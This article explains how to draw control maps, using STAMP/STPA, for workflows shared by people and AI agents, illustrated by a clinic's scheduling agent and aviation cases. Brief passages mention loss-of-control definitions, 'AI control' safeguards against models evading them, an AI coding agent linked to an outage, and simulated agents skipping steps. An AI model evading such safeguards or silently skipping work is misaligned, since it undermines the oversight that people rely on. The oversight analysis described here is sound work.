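# Mapping who controls what in workflows that combine people and AI agents

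## The parts of a control loop

A control map is a diagram or table of work shared by people and software that shows who directs whom and what each can see and stop. Safety researchers have begun to draw these maps for work involving AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools to complete a task. The main method comes from safety engineering, where control means keeping a process within limits.

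A medical practice might use an agent to manage its appointment book. When a doctor falls ill, the agent works out new times for the forty patients due that afternoon. The receptionist's screen shows one line, "40 appointments moved, no conflicts", above an Approve button. She cannot see which patients are moving or how long each will now wait. Nothing in the line gives her a reason to refuse, so she presses the button, and within seconds the agent has changed the book and texted all forty patients. Ten minutes later a man rings to say that the wound check he was expecting today is now in three weeks. The screen also has a Cancel button, but it only stops changes that the agent has not yet made, and the agent has already made them all.

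The receptionist was formally in charge, since nothing happened without her approval. But she could not have judged the batch, and she heard of the mistake too late to stop it.

### Building up one loop

Safety engineers describe the relation between the receptionist and the agent as a loop. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) draw it as two boxes with an arrow running each way between them. The upper box is the *controller*, a person, team, program or AI agent that makes decisions to direct something else towards a goal. The lower box is the *controlled process*, whatever the controller directs. Here the receptionist is the controller and the agent is the controlled process.

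The downward arrow stands for *control actions*, the commands, approvals, limits or settings that a controller uses to direct a process. The receptionist has two, Approve and Cancel. She would have a third if the practice let her cap the number of appointments the agent may move at once. The upward arrow stands for *feedback*, the information a controller gets about the state of what it controls. The receptionist's feedback is one line of text.

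Explaining why the receptionist pressed Approve takes two more parts, which Leveson and Thomas put inside the controller's box. The *process model* is what the controller believes about the process. In a person, engineers usually call it the mental model. The receptionist believed that the new times were reasonable, perhaps because earlier batches had turned out fine. The *control algorithm* is how the controller decides what to do, given those beliefs. It can be a program's code or a person's procedure or rule of thumb. The receptionist's was probably something like "approve if the agent reports no conflicts".

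*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) uses a thermostat as the simplest example. Its process model contains little more than the current temperature and the set point. When the temperature falls below the set point, the thermostat turns on the heater. New readings update the model as the room warms, and the thermostat turns the heater off when the temperature reaches the set point. Air traffic control requires a model with a very large number of variables, but it contains the same kinds of information: how the variables should relate to each other, their current values, and how the process can move from one state to another.

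A command may be slow to reach the process, the process may be slow to respond, and sensors may report only at intervals. Leveson points out that these lags limit how quickly and how far a controller can correct a disturbance. At the practice, the agent needed seconds to text forty patients, while the receptionist's first useful feedback took ten minutes and came by telephone. According to Leveson, a common remedy is to delegate decisions to a lower level that gets its information sooner. That is one reason to let an agent rearrange the appointment book, but the practice gave the agent no rule about which visits can wait.

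### Four conditions for control

Leveson takes from earlier work a list of four conditions that a controller must meet. It must have a goal, be able to affect the state of the system, have a model of the system, and be able to find out what state the system is in. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who write about safety management in nuclear power, give nearly the same list, but with a preference function in place of the goal. The difference can matter, for example when a receptionist has room for only one more patient this week and must choose between a wound check and a routine review. The goal of keeping waits short doesn't determine which should come first.

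In Leveson's scheme, the goal is a set of safety constraints, limits that each controller must enforce on whatever is below it. Nobody had told the receptionist that checks after surgery must happen on the day the surgeon set, so she might have approved the batch even with the full list in front of her. Leveson argues that anyone who delegates decisions must spell out the values that should guide them. She cites the losses of a Milstar satellite, the Mars Climate Orbiter and the Mars Polar Lander. All three accident reports named a poorly handled move from close oversight to looser supervision as a factor.

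A controller can also have a clear goal and a correct picture of events but be unable to act. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, were blocked by software unless it detected signs that the plane was on the ground, such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed. The block was meant to keep pilots from deploying the reversers in the air. On one very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water, so the software did not detect those signs and the pilots could not use the reversers. The plane ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

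The model has to cover what a command will do as well as the current situation. In another of Leveson and Thomas's cases, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software, as designed, substituted a better-placed missile, which was live. Apparently nobody involved knew of this rule, so the pilot had a goal and a working trigger but didn't know what the trigger would do.

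Without observation, the controller's model drifts from the facts and the controller cannot notice. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring at Zeebrugge believing that the doors to the car deck were shut. The assistant boatswain was responsible for closing them, and the first officer was supposed to check. To keep to schedule, the first officer returned to the wheelhouse before the ship cast off, as was common practice. The doors were still open, and the ferry capsized. The receptionist was in a similar position to the captain, because her screen looked the same for good and bad batches.

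### A loss in which no part broke

People tend to search for weak points in a workflow by looking for parts that might fail. Leveson's best-known counterexample to this approach is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that lost contact for good when it reached Mars on 3 December 1999.

The lander had to cut its descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor for detecting the ground, and the flight software shut down the engines when any one sensor signalled contact. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and engineers knew that the movement usually set off a brief false signal. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and set a touchdown marker after two positive readings in a row, but nothing cleared the marker. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the shutdown logic became active. The software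 first checked for a sensor stuck in the "on" position and found none, because the false signal had ended. It then cut the engines because the old marker was still set. The lander would have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second.

That reconstruction comes from the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission. The inquiry board had little doubt that this was the probable cause but could not rule out others, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The project had left out this capability to save money. The board thought the decision was defensible for the project, which only had to land, but not for NASA's Mars programme, which had to learn from each landing before attempting the next.

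In this control loop, the software was the controller and the descending spacecraft was the process. The software had a goal, the power to act and sensors to read. Its process model held the false value "landed", and the control algorithm acted on that value as programmed. According to JPL, the project preparing a lander for 2001 fixed the fault by adding one line of code that resets the marker.

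Leveson calls this a component interaction accident because the legs and the software each worked as specified and the loss came from how they interacted. The JPL board puts more blame on the software. It found that the software was required to ignore false touchdown signals, but that the requirements did not describe the ones leg deployment produces, and it refers to a software error that testing missed. Whether the software met its requirements is therefore open to argument. On either account no part broke, and more reliable sensors or computers would not have prevented the loss, because the software's designers had not been given what the engineers knew about the legs.

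Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL specialists had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of mission loss. Lockheed Martin Astronautics, the contractor, described the software's design and testing to them, and they had no concerns after that. Like the receptionist, they were supposed to catch a problem but were relying on a summary.

### Controller and controlled process at once

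The agent at the practice is a controlled process when the receptionist presses Approve and a controller when it writes to the appointment book. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft automation the same way, as taking commands from the flight crew and reporting back to them while commanding and monitoring the plane's physical systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) finds the same double role in AI systems. A drawing of the practice therefore stacks several loops, with the practice manager above the receptionist, the receptionist above the agent, and the agent above the book. An orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns work to other agents, adds another layer.

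Nearly everything the receptionist learns about the book reaches her through the agent, so an error in the agent's process model is likely to turn up in hers. The patient's telephone call was the only feedback that did not pass through the agent. Leveson describes a similar change in industry. Operators of mechanical plant once stood close enough to use almost all their senses, and designers have found it hard to make computer displays as informative. Speed makes matters worse. Barrett and colleagues suggest that because people and AI can work at such different speeds, control actions that come at the wrong time, or last for the wrong length of time, could be particularly hard to prevent.

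Engineers call the arrangement of controllers, control actions and feedback that keeps a system within its limits a control structure. In a diagram of this structure, a downward arrow means only that a controller can send a command. Leveson and Thomas warn readers not to confuse this with obedience. For example, air traffic control can instruct a flight crew, but the radio may be out, the instruction may be wrong, or the pilots may not follow it. A major aim of the analysis is to work out what happens in such cases. Similarly, an agent whose prompt tells it never to move a wound check is under a control action, whether or not it complies.

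Control also requires authority, not just influence. The patient who rang changed what the receptionist did next, but he had no authority over her. Leveson and Thomas use vertical arrows only for control and authority, and draw other communication sideways. Where it is unclear whether something counts as control, a map needs explicit rules. Control need not be strict. Leveson follows the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen in counting a performance objective as control even where it leaves people wide freedom in how to meet it, though someone still needs feedback on whether they do.

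Writers on AI often use "control" differently. Barrett and colleagues collect several definitions of "loss of control". In the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, the term covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report reserves it for AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Researchers also use "AI control" for work on safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get round them. The threshold for losing control is far lower in safety engineering. By that standard, the practice lost control of its appointment book when a wound check slipped by three weeks, even though anyone in the office could still have switched the agent off.

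### STAMP and the four steps of STPA

Leveson based her approach on an accident model called System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). It draws on the systems theory that engineers and biologists developed after the Second World War and on aerospace safety work of the 1950s. STAMP explains accidents as failures to enforce limits on a system's behaviour, whereas older models trace a chain of failing parts. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method, based on STAMP, for finding hazards before accidents happen.

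1. Define the purpose. The analyst asks the people responsible which losses they want to prevent, a loss being any outcome they regard as unacceptable, and decides where the system ends. The analyst then names the hazards: states of the system that lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. For the practice, harm to a patient is a loss, and a wound check that stands in the book later than the surgeon ordered is a hazard. Most wounds would heal anyway; the worst case is an infected one.
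2. Model the control structure as a set of loops. The resulting diagram or table is the control map.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which lead to a hazard in a stated context because a controller gives them, withholds them, mistimes them or holds them for the wrong duration. One example is that the receptionist approves a batch that moves a wound check past the surgeon's date.
4. Identify loss scenarios, the reasons why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might have no effect. The summary line may leave out the dates. The agent may have the wound check on file as a routine review. Or the receptionist may spot the problem and press Cancel after the texts have gone.

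## How a control map differs from an organisational chart

In the second step of STPA, the analyst draws the control structure. The medical practice might already have four documents that seem like a good starting point: an organisational chart, a responsibility matrix, a flow chart of how staff rebook patients, and the list of permissions in its appointment software. All four could have been accurate on the day the wound check slipped by three weeks.

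The responsibility matrix, or RACI table, is the least familiar of these outside project management. Temple University's *What RACI Stands For* (2025), a handout for students, explains the letters. Responsible people do the work, and the one Accountable person owns the outcome and makes the final decisions. Consulted people give advice in a two-way exchange, while Informed people only receive updates. The handout's template is for a project to set up an AI agent, and it gives the agent its own column beside the IT manager and the provost.

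| Description | What a box means | What a line means | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational chart | A person, post or department | One reports to the other | Who manages whom? | Software, suppliers, and what anyone can see of the work |
| RACI table | A cell: one role's part in one task | No lines; a letter in the cell gives the part | Who does, answers for, advises on or hears about each task? | Whether the accountable person can see the work or stop it |
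| Process diagram | A step or a decision | What happens next | In what order does the work happen? | Who can change or halt a step, and what they know when they do |
| List of access permissions | An entry: an account and a resource | No lines; the entry gives the right to read or change | What will the software let each account do? | Who should use the right, for what purpose and on what information |
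| Control map | A controller or a controlled process | Down, a control action; up, feedback; sideways, other information | Who can direct or stop what, and how do they learn the result? | The order of steps, who employs whom, physical layout, and whether anyone obeys |

A RACI table for that afternoon would look complete. It would list the agent as responsible, the receptionist as accountable, perhaps another doctor as consulted, and the patients as informed, since they were texted within seconds. It would not show that the receptionist had only one line to go on when she gave her approval. The flow chart would correctly place her approval before the texts. The permission list would correctly give the agent the right to change the book, but it would not show that nobody had told the agent which visits could wait.

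### Directing people who work for someone else

An American airline pilot works for the airline, and most of the air traffic controllers who direct the flight work for the Federal Aviation Administration. They have no manager in common, so no organisational chart connects them, but the controllers give the pilot orders. Under *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a pilot who has accepted a clearance may depart from it only after getting an amended one, in an emergency, or in response to an advisory from the aircraft's collision avoidance system. A pilot who is unsure what a clearance means must ask at once, and one who departs from it in an emergency or to follow an advisory must tell air traffic control as soon as possible. The rule creates a command path and part of the feedback path between two organisations.

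Leveson and Thomas put air traffic control above the flight crew because its goals are wider. The crew tries to land one aircraft smoothly, while the controllers keep many aircraft apart and move as many as possible through the airspace. The crew may not know how its flight fits into the wider traffic. A pilot's emergency declaration sets off a response on the ground, but the declaration is feedback because pilots have no authority over the controllers.

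The arrangement is not a simple chain of command. The pilot has the last word on the aircraft, and the exception for collision warnings lets software take priority over a human controller's instruction. The pilot can also switch the software to a mode that withholds those advisories. Leveson and Thomas write that this option assumes pilots will use it only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways.

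### Responsibility, authority and accountability

People often confuse responsibility, authority and accountability, which are easier to separate in aviation. Responsibility is the duty to get something done or keep it within limits. Authority is the recognised right to decide or give orders about it. Accountability means having to answer for the result. A US rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, gives one person all three. The pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. A pilot who breaks a rule in an emergency must send the head of the aviation agency a written report if asked.

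Leveson and Thomas recommend recording responsibility, authority and accountability for each function in an organisation's control structure, because different people often hold them. Sometimes this separation is deliberate. In one of their examples, an independent authority decides whether a design is ready for the next stage, because a project manager with a deadline is badly placed to judge, and someone more senior settles disputes between the two. Delegation also separates the three, since a manager can hand over a task and the right to make decisions about it but still have to answer for the result.

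An AI agent can have a task and permission to carry it out, but nobody can usefully discipline it or call it to account, so some separation of authority from accountability is unavoidable. According to McDaniel (2026), a Gartner analyst, after a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services that the *Financial Times* attributed to an AI coding agent, the company blamed the people who had let the agent's code into production.

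The separation becomes dangerous when the person accountable for the work has neither the authority to change it nor the feedback to judge it. The receptionist had the authority but lacked the feedback. Safety staff often have the feedback but lack the authority, and Leveson and Thomas say a common mistake is making safety an advisory function with little influence on day-to-day operations.

### A job that belonged to nobody

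Leveson and Thomas use the example of a company that designs complex products for government and commercial customers. The company is a composite, because they could not publish what they had learned inside real firms, so it illustrates the method but does not show how common the problems are. Its goal is to deliver on time, within budget and to the customer's satisfaction. In interviews, its staff might complain that projects start with unrealistic budgets, that managers skip milestone reviews and expect the next phase to catch any problems, and that decision-makers do not get the information they need.

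Four controllers at the same level of the control structure have to fit their work together on each project. Everyone assumes that they coordinate, but nobody has the job of making sure they do. The president could in principle do it, but Leveson and Thomas think this is unlikely to be appropriate. Four departments side by side look normal on an organisational chart. A RACI table would show the gap only if someone thought to add a row for coordination.

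The same company also has the opposite fault. Project management and programme management both have risk management among their duties, and executive management looks after business risk, yet according to the analysis, important risks sometimes go unaddressed. Four functions share quality and safety, but the milestone reviews include no analysis of either, and project managers are rewarded more for meeting the schedule and budget than for quality or safety. Leveson and Thomas make the general point that nobody is responsible for safety if everyone is.

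They are also wary of pushing responsibility for safety down to the people nearest the work, which they associate with organisations that have many accidents. Those people know their own part well but cannot see the others, so they can't prevent unsafe interactions between parts. This seems to conflict with Leveson's advice to delegate decisions when information travels slowly. The two are compatible if the lower level controls its own process and a higher level sets limits wherever processes meet. For instance, the agent at the practice could choose the new times, but only a doctor could decide which kinds of visit must not move.

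### Where charts and control disagree

Some controllers have no reporting line to the work they control. If the practice rents its agent's underlying model from a supplier, a new version could change how the agent ranks patients overnight, though nobody at the supplier appears on the practice's chart. An outside contractor who sets the agent's permissions is also missing from the chart. If the contractor had withheld the right to send texts, the receptionist would have had time to use her Cancel button. *Managing Core Competencies of the Organization* (Krebs, 1996) made a similar complaint about charts before such agents existed. In its example, a research executive's chart omits customers, vendors and regulators.

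A manager can also have very little control over people who formally report to them. Krackhardt and Hanson (1993), in *Informal Networks*, describe a bank branch that had split into two groups. One worked peak weekday hours, and the other, mainly tellers and administrators, worked quiet hours and Saturdays. The branch manager was formally in charge of both, but he worked weekdays and held staff meetings in the morning, when the second group was absent. Customers complained that staff in the second group were indifferent and even rude. The manager did not know that this group had its own way of working until he saw a map of who talked to whom. He then moved the meetings and mixed the shifts and training, and customer satisfaction rose over six months.

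Software can take over a manager's job of assigning work. If an orchestrator hands out the day's tasks, a team leader may still write the appraisals but no longer decide what anyone does.

Organisational charts tend to omit software controllers altogether. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in coastal Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries, they all shut down, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device worked as designed, but its process model could not distinguish theft from transport by ferry. The ferry operator had no reason to list the device anywhere.

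Companies can put their AI agents on the organisational chart. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, argue that an agent still needs a boss, and some regulators now require or encourage registers of agents. A named boss helps with accountability, but being in effect the agent's boss did not help the receptionist see the forty new times.

The last mismatch is feedback that reaches someone who cannot act on it. At the bank Krackhardt and Hanson studied, customers asked tellers about services, but the tellers could not answer promptly because branch managers had not passed on the information. Senior managers sent a memo ordering branch managers to communicate more, both with their own staff and with other branches. A study of 24 branches then found that the amount of communication did not distinguish the most profitable ones. Branches with two-way communication at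 all levels were 70% more profitable than those with one-way communication. This is only a correlation, and people may find it easier to talk in a thriving branch, but it fits the idea that information helps only if it reaches someone who can use it.

### Written rules and unwritten influence

Much of what shapes a decision is settled long before the work begins. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016), a doctoral thesis by a US Air Force officer, proposes the Explicit-Influence Map to show these earlier influences. Each box is a document, such as a law, directive, instruction or technical standard, and arrows run from each document to those that take their authority from it. Montes's example runs from the federal law on the armed forces to the briefing formats of a single flight-test squadron. Compiling the documents took several months, and none of the staff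 Montes spoke to knew of all the instructions that affected their own work.

Montes uses a fatal accident to show how a reader could trace a rule on the map. In 2009 an F-22 fighter crashed during a test that required very steep dives. Temporary notices first limited dive angles, and those limits later became standing policy. Testers then developed a better measure, the number of seconds left to pull out of a dive before a crash becomes unavoidable, and minimum values for it replaced the angle limits. A crew member could follow this change on the map from the standing policy to the preflight briefing.

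The map covers only written influence, so it leaves out the informal side of an organisation. Montes treats unwritten influence separately. Assembly-line workers who grumble over lunch about a feature of their display, for example, may all gradually stop using it. An analyst needs experienced staff to find such habits. Montes also held that only people are open to unwritten influence, because a machine's rules are in its design or code. That is hard to maintain for an agent built on a language model, which can pick up habits from its training text that nobody wrote down as rules. The agent's standing prompt, however, is a written influence and belongs on the map.

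Surveys can reveal some of the unwritten part. Krackhardt and Hanson ask employees whom they go to for advice, whom they trust and whom they talk to about work, and discount any answer that the other person does not confirm. They found that managers can usually describe the ties of the five or six people closest to them but are often wrong about everyone else. The head of one computer company believed that his chief of field design, who regularly told colleagues they were stupid, was at the centre of the division's trust network, but the survey showed that he was at its edge.

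The authors based these cases on companies they had worked with and gave them fictional names, so the cases can't show how typical such errors are. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers were already writing about informal structures that could undermine the formal ones, according to *Dynamic Silos* (2021), a study of communication during the Covid-19 pandemic. Data from Microsoft suggest that communication only partly follows the formal hierarchy. Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022), in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, found that communication among the company's roughly 200,000 employees clusters around that hierarchy. They note that much of the earlier knowledge came from the emails of Enron, an unusually dysfunctional company. In *The Effects of Enterprise Social Media on Communication Networks* (2025), Microsoft employees' centrality in the email network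 correlated only weakly with seniority (−0.21 with level in the hierarchy and 0.27 with number of subordinates).

A network map can suggest where to look for control, but it isn't a control map, because advice and trust are not authority. In the "bow tie" pattern that Krackhardt and Hanson describe, many people depend on one colleague but not on each other. That colleague has far more power than the organisational chart suggests, and may be directing work that nobody has recognised as theirs. An orchestrator is in the same position by design if every other agent must pass its results through it.

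### When a simpler document is enough

An organisational chart is enough for questions about employment, such as who approves leave or who hears a complaint about a colleague. A RACI table is enough when the main worry is that two people will do the same job or that nobody will. It works best when people can see each other's progress and have time to undo a mistake, as when a committee writes its annual report. In such cases it is probably a better choice than a control map, which takes effort to draw, because it is quick to fill in and easy to correct.

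The practice could have relied on a RACI table while the receptionist moved appointments herself, by phone, one at a time, because she heard each patient's objection before she changed the booking. Once the agent could move forty appointments and text everyone within seconds, the table could still list her as accountable, but she heard objections only after the bookings had changed. An agent that pays supplier invoices raises the same problem, and the money may be hard to get back.

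## Drawing the boundary and finding out who controls whom

The medical practice could draw its control map in seven steps.

1. Name the losses and hazards.
2. Decide where the system ends.
3. Choose how much detail to show.
4. Gather evidence about who directs what.
5. List the controllers and the responsibilities of each.
6. Work out which control actions each responsibility needs.
7. Draw the map, starting with a few boxes and adding detail where it matters.

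Most of this order comes from Leveson and Thomas, who think STPA is most efficient while engineers are still designing the system and can decide who the controllers will be. The practice's workflow is already running, so the analyst has to find out who the controllers are, and gathering evidence will probably take the most time.

### Losses, hazards and the boundary

To find the losses, Leveson and Thomas suggest listing everyone with a stake in the system, asking what each of them values, and turning each answer into something to avoid. Patients value their health and privacy, the doctors want full clinics, and the owner wants to keep the practice's licence. The losses might include harm to a patient, private details reaching the wrong person, and an afternoon of empty slots. No loss should name a part of the system or a cause. "The agent makes a mistake" is a poor choice, as is "human error",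 because the analyst would be blaming one culprit before looking for other ways a wound check could be delayed or missed.

Each hazard must be something that the people running the system can prevent. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", which only restates the problem. They also exclude any state that the system needs to work. For example, an aircraft in flight could crash, but flight is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly. Similarly, "the agent can change appointments" is not a hazard if the practice bought the agent to do that.

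Each hazard can be reworded as a constraint. "A wound check is booked for later than the surgeon ordered" becomes "every wound check must be booked for the surgeon's date or earlier". A second type of constraint applies when the first is broken. In this case, someone must notice the late check and rebook it in time. Nobody at the practice had that job, and in the end the patient did it by telephone.

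The advice is to draw the boundary around whatever the system's designers have some control over. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power station, whose engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the nearest town is, but can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. At the practice, the staff, the agent, its prompt and permissions, and the appointment book all belong inside the boundary, while how fast a wound heals is outside it. Harm to patients still belongs on the list of losses, because a loss can depend on things outside the boundary.

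A boundary drawn tightly round the receptionist, the agent and the book would leave out the contractor who gave the agent permission to send texts. A boundary can also be too wide. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study a typical AI developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They put the boundary at the edge of the company and treat society as a separate stakeholder at a higher level. They concede that this seems to understate the stakes, but expect that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. That seems a reasonable choice for a map of one company, but a map of what a regulator could do would need a wider boundary.

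### How much detail to show

Leveson and Thomas start with few boxes and merge whatever they can. Two or three pilots become "flight crew", and the many buttons and levers in a cockpit become "climb". A remote pilot's command may travel through a console, a network switch, a satellite and a radio receiver before reaching the aircraft, but the first map needs only one line for it. Carlucci and colleagues keep their main map to three controllers (the company's safety and security staff, its software engineers and the coding agent) above one controlled process, the company's code. They judged that a full model of monitoring, code review and access control would be too dense for an exploratory study.

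It makes sense to split a box when the people inside it have different rights or see different things. The practice can start with one box for "reception" and split it in two if it finds that only the morning receptionist has a Cancel button.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as policies, contracts, job descriptions and prompts | What someone intended, and which jobs nobody has in writing | Whether anyone does the work that way |
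| Interviews | Reasons, workarounds, and who people think is in charge | Whether they are right, especially about other people's work |
| Configuration and credentials | What the software will let each account do today | Who is behind a shared account, and whether the right is ever used |
| Logs | What happened, in what order and under which account | Why it happened, what people did outside the software, and what could happen but has not |
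| Direct observation | How people work, including what they look at before they act | Rare events, steps too fast to watch, and how people behave unobserved |

At the practice, the five kinds of evidence could easily disagree. The receptionist's job description might make her responsible for checking changes. In an interview, she might say that she reads the summary and approves a batch if the summary reports no conflicts. The permission settings would show that the agent can text patients without her, and the log might show that she approves most batches within five seconds. An analyst who sat beside her for an afternoon could find that the telephone usually rings while she is reading.

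The job description states who should check, the settings determine who can change the book, and the log records who did, so they can differ without any of them being false. An analyst who lets one kind of evidence overrule the others will miss these differences, which the map is often meant to show.

Credentials need particular care with AI agents. If the agent logs in with the receptionist's account, the software will attribute its changes to her, and the log won't show which of them made each change. Interviews can also mislead. The bank manager whose Saturday staff had their own way of working would have described his branch confidently but incorrectly.

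### Finding controllers in documents

Documents are often the easiest evidence to get, and an analyst can learn a lot from what they leave out. *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015), a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, sets out Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a procedure for studying these omissions. It starts from a concept of operations, a plain-language description of how a future system is meant to run. Such descriptions contain little technical detail and many unstated assumptions.

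Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, show how it works on a US plan for aircraft to fly agreed paths through space and time. The analyst takes the document passage by passage and asks four questions:

- What is the passage about?
- Which part of a control loop is that: a controller, a controlled process, a sensor that reports on the process, or an actuator that carries out a command?
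- What does it do in that role?
- What in the text justifies the choice?

One passage of the plan describes monitoring in the aircraft and on the ground to check whether a plane is keeping to its path. The analyst treats monitoring as a sensor and draws two loops, one for each monitor. The passage also supplies most of the airborne loop. The pilot's function is the controller, the aircraft is the controlled process, and its intended and actual positions go into the process model. After doing this for the whole document, the analyst joins the loops into one control structure.

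The analyst then searches the structure three times. The first search is for safety constraints that nobody is responsible for, or that conflict with another goal. The second is for loops in which the controller has no goal, cannot act or cannot find out what is happening. The third is for controllers that direct the same process without coordinating.

The first search revealed a conflict in the plan. Air traffic controllers had to keep aircraft apart and keep each one on its agreed path. An instruction that returned one aircraft to its path could bring it too close to another, so Fleming and Leveson added a requirement that separation comes first. The third search showed that an aircraft could receive paths from both air traffic control and its airline's dispatchers.

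An earlier hazard analysis of the same plan listed "human error" as a cause of one hazard and "extensive testing" as the remedy for software errors. Neither would help a designer much. Fleming and Leveson report that STECA finds many more kinds of scenario than such analyses do. They developed the method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Still, the conflict between separation and path-keeping is a good example of a problem that the label "human error" would hide.

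Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA to AI developers. The developers publish no concept of operations for their internal use of agents, so the researchers wrote one from published safety frameworks and other official documents. In the first pass, they built the control structure using only information in these documents. Where the documents did not cover part of the governance arrangements, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. This pass produced about 50 findings on completeness and consistency, including several control actions with no named controller. In the second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with other evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown.

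STECA's rule against guessing is its most useful part for a small organisation. If the practice's policy contains the sentence "changes to urgent visits are reviewed daily", an analyst who knows the practice will probably assume that a doctor reviews them. Under STECA, the analyst would write "controller: none named" and then ask who does it. Policies often leave out the controller in passive sentences like this one, which let the writer avoid saying who does the work.

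Carlucci and colleagues caution that an owner missing from public documents may still exist inside the company. A policy can also name an owner who left two years ago. Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, how documents say the work goes, from work as done, how it goes in practice. STECA recovers only work as imagined.

### Finding hand-overs in logs

Process mining is a set of techniques for reconstructing how work actually flowed from the logs that software keeps. In *Discovering Social Networks from Event Logs*, van der Aalst, Reijers and Song use it to find out who passes work to whom. Each event in the log must record a case (such as one insurance claim), an activity and the person who performed it, and the events must be in order. If John's activity on a case comes directly before Mike's, the technique counts one hand-over from John to Mike.

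Their worked example has 19 events, five cases and six people. Mike and Carol do the same two activities, but Mike exchanges work only with John, and Carol only with Sue. Four of the five cases end with Pete, who never passes anything on. *An Experimental Comparison of Alternative Techniques for Event-Log Augmentation* shows that in 2025 researchers were still building networks from hand-overs of work.

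The 2025 comparison treats the interaction between workers as one of the main things to study in a log, but a hand-over need not involve control. The network would look the same whether Pete is the manager who signs off each case or the clerk who files it. To tell which he is, the analyst has to look at what his activity is and whether he can refuse.

van der Aalst and colleagues describe other limits. Steps that people do by hand or in another department's system may leave no event, and someone on leave during the period will seem to work with nobody. A busy hospital team may take an X-ray and remove a drain in the wrong order, and the log will record this as faithfully as it records normal practice. Staff also have a right to know about the monitoring. Under the Dutch privacy law that the paper discusses, employees must be aware that logs can track their performance. Replacing names with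 roles avoids most of the problem, and a control map needs only roles.

In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) adapt process mining to AI agents. Their log format records user prompts, model calls, tool uses and transfers of work between agents as separate events. They tested it on 371 cases from a simulated coffee shop run by four agents. The order agent passed work to the inventory agent 191 times and to the customer service agent 66 times, and the inventory agent passed work to the barista agent 180 times. The log also showed that the order agent sometimes skipped calculating the total, and that among similar orders the barista agent estimated the preparation time in 13 cases and left it out in 4.

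The figures show that the technique can recover hand-overs, but they don't show how often real agents skip steps. Eighteen practitioners produced the cases in a workshop, the researchers provoked some of the failures, and all four agents ran on the same model, GPT-4.1. The format also treats one conversation as one case. If a customer places an order and then complains about yesterday's coffee, the complaint will look like part of the order. Some models keep no record of their reasoning, so an analyst can see that an agent skipped a step but not why.

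### From responsibilities to control actions

After gathering the evidence, the analyst lists the controllers and what each must do to meet the constraints, then derives the control actions from that list. Leveson and Thomas show this with an aircraft's wheel brakes. The hazard is that an aircraft on the ground comes too close to other objects, and one constraint is that it must slow down quickly enough after landing or an abandoned take-off. The flight crew and a computer called the brake system control unit share the work of controlling the brakes.

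| Controller | Responsibility | Control action it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Decide when and how to brake | Brake manually |
| Flight crew | Choose automatic braking and prepare the computer for it | Arm and set the computer |
| Flight crew | Monitor braking and take over if the computer malfunctions | Disarm the computer and brake manually |
| Brake computer | Apply the brakes when the crew asks, and automatically after landing or an abandoned take-off | Send a brake command to the wheels |
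| Brake computer | Prevent skids | Pulse the brakes |

The wheel brakes, too, are responsible for something, slowing the wheels on command, but they need no control action because they direct nothing below them. To take over from a faulty computer, the crew also needs feedback about the fault.

The same exercise at the practice exposes gaps. If a doctor is responsible for deciding which visits must not move, the doctor needs a way to protect a visit, and the appointment software may not have one. If the practice manager is responsible for how much the agent does at once, the manager needs a way to cap it. It is also worthwhile to start from each control action and check who is responsible for it. The agent can text patients, for example, but nobody is responsible for deciding when a patient should hear about a change.

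### Goal, supervision and authority

For many pairs on the list, it will be obvious who controls whom. For the rest, Leveson and Thomas offer three tests:

- **Goal.** A controller makes decisions on purpose to achieve something. A thermometer can report a high temperature without any part in the aim of keeping a room cool.
- **Supervision.** A controller typically monitors what is below it, is better placed to judge the results, and steps in when necessary.
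- **Authority.** The controlled party generally has to follow the controller's instructions, and cannot give orders back.

Setting priorities or issuing standard procedures is a less direct form of control. Causing a reaction, as the patient's telephone call did, is not enough to count as control.

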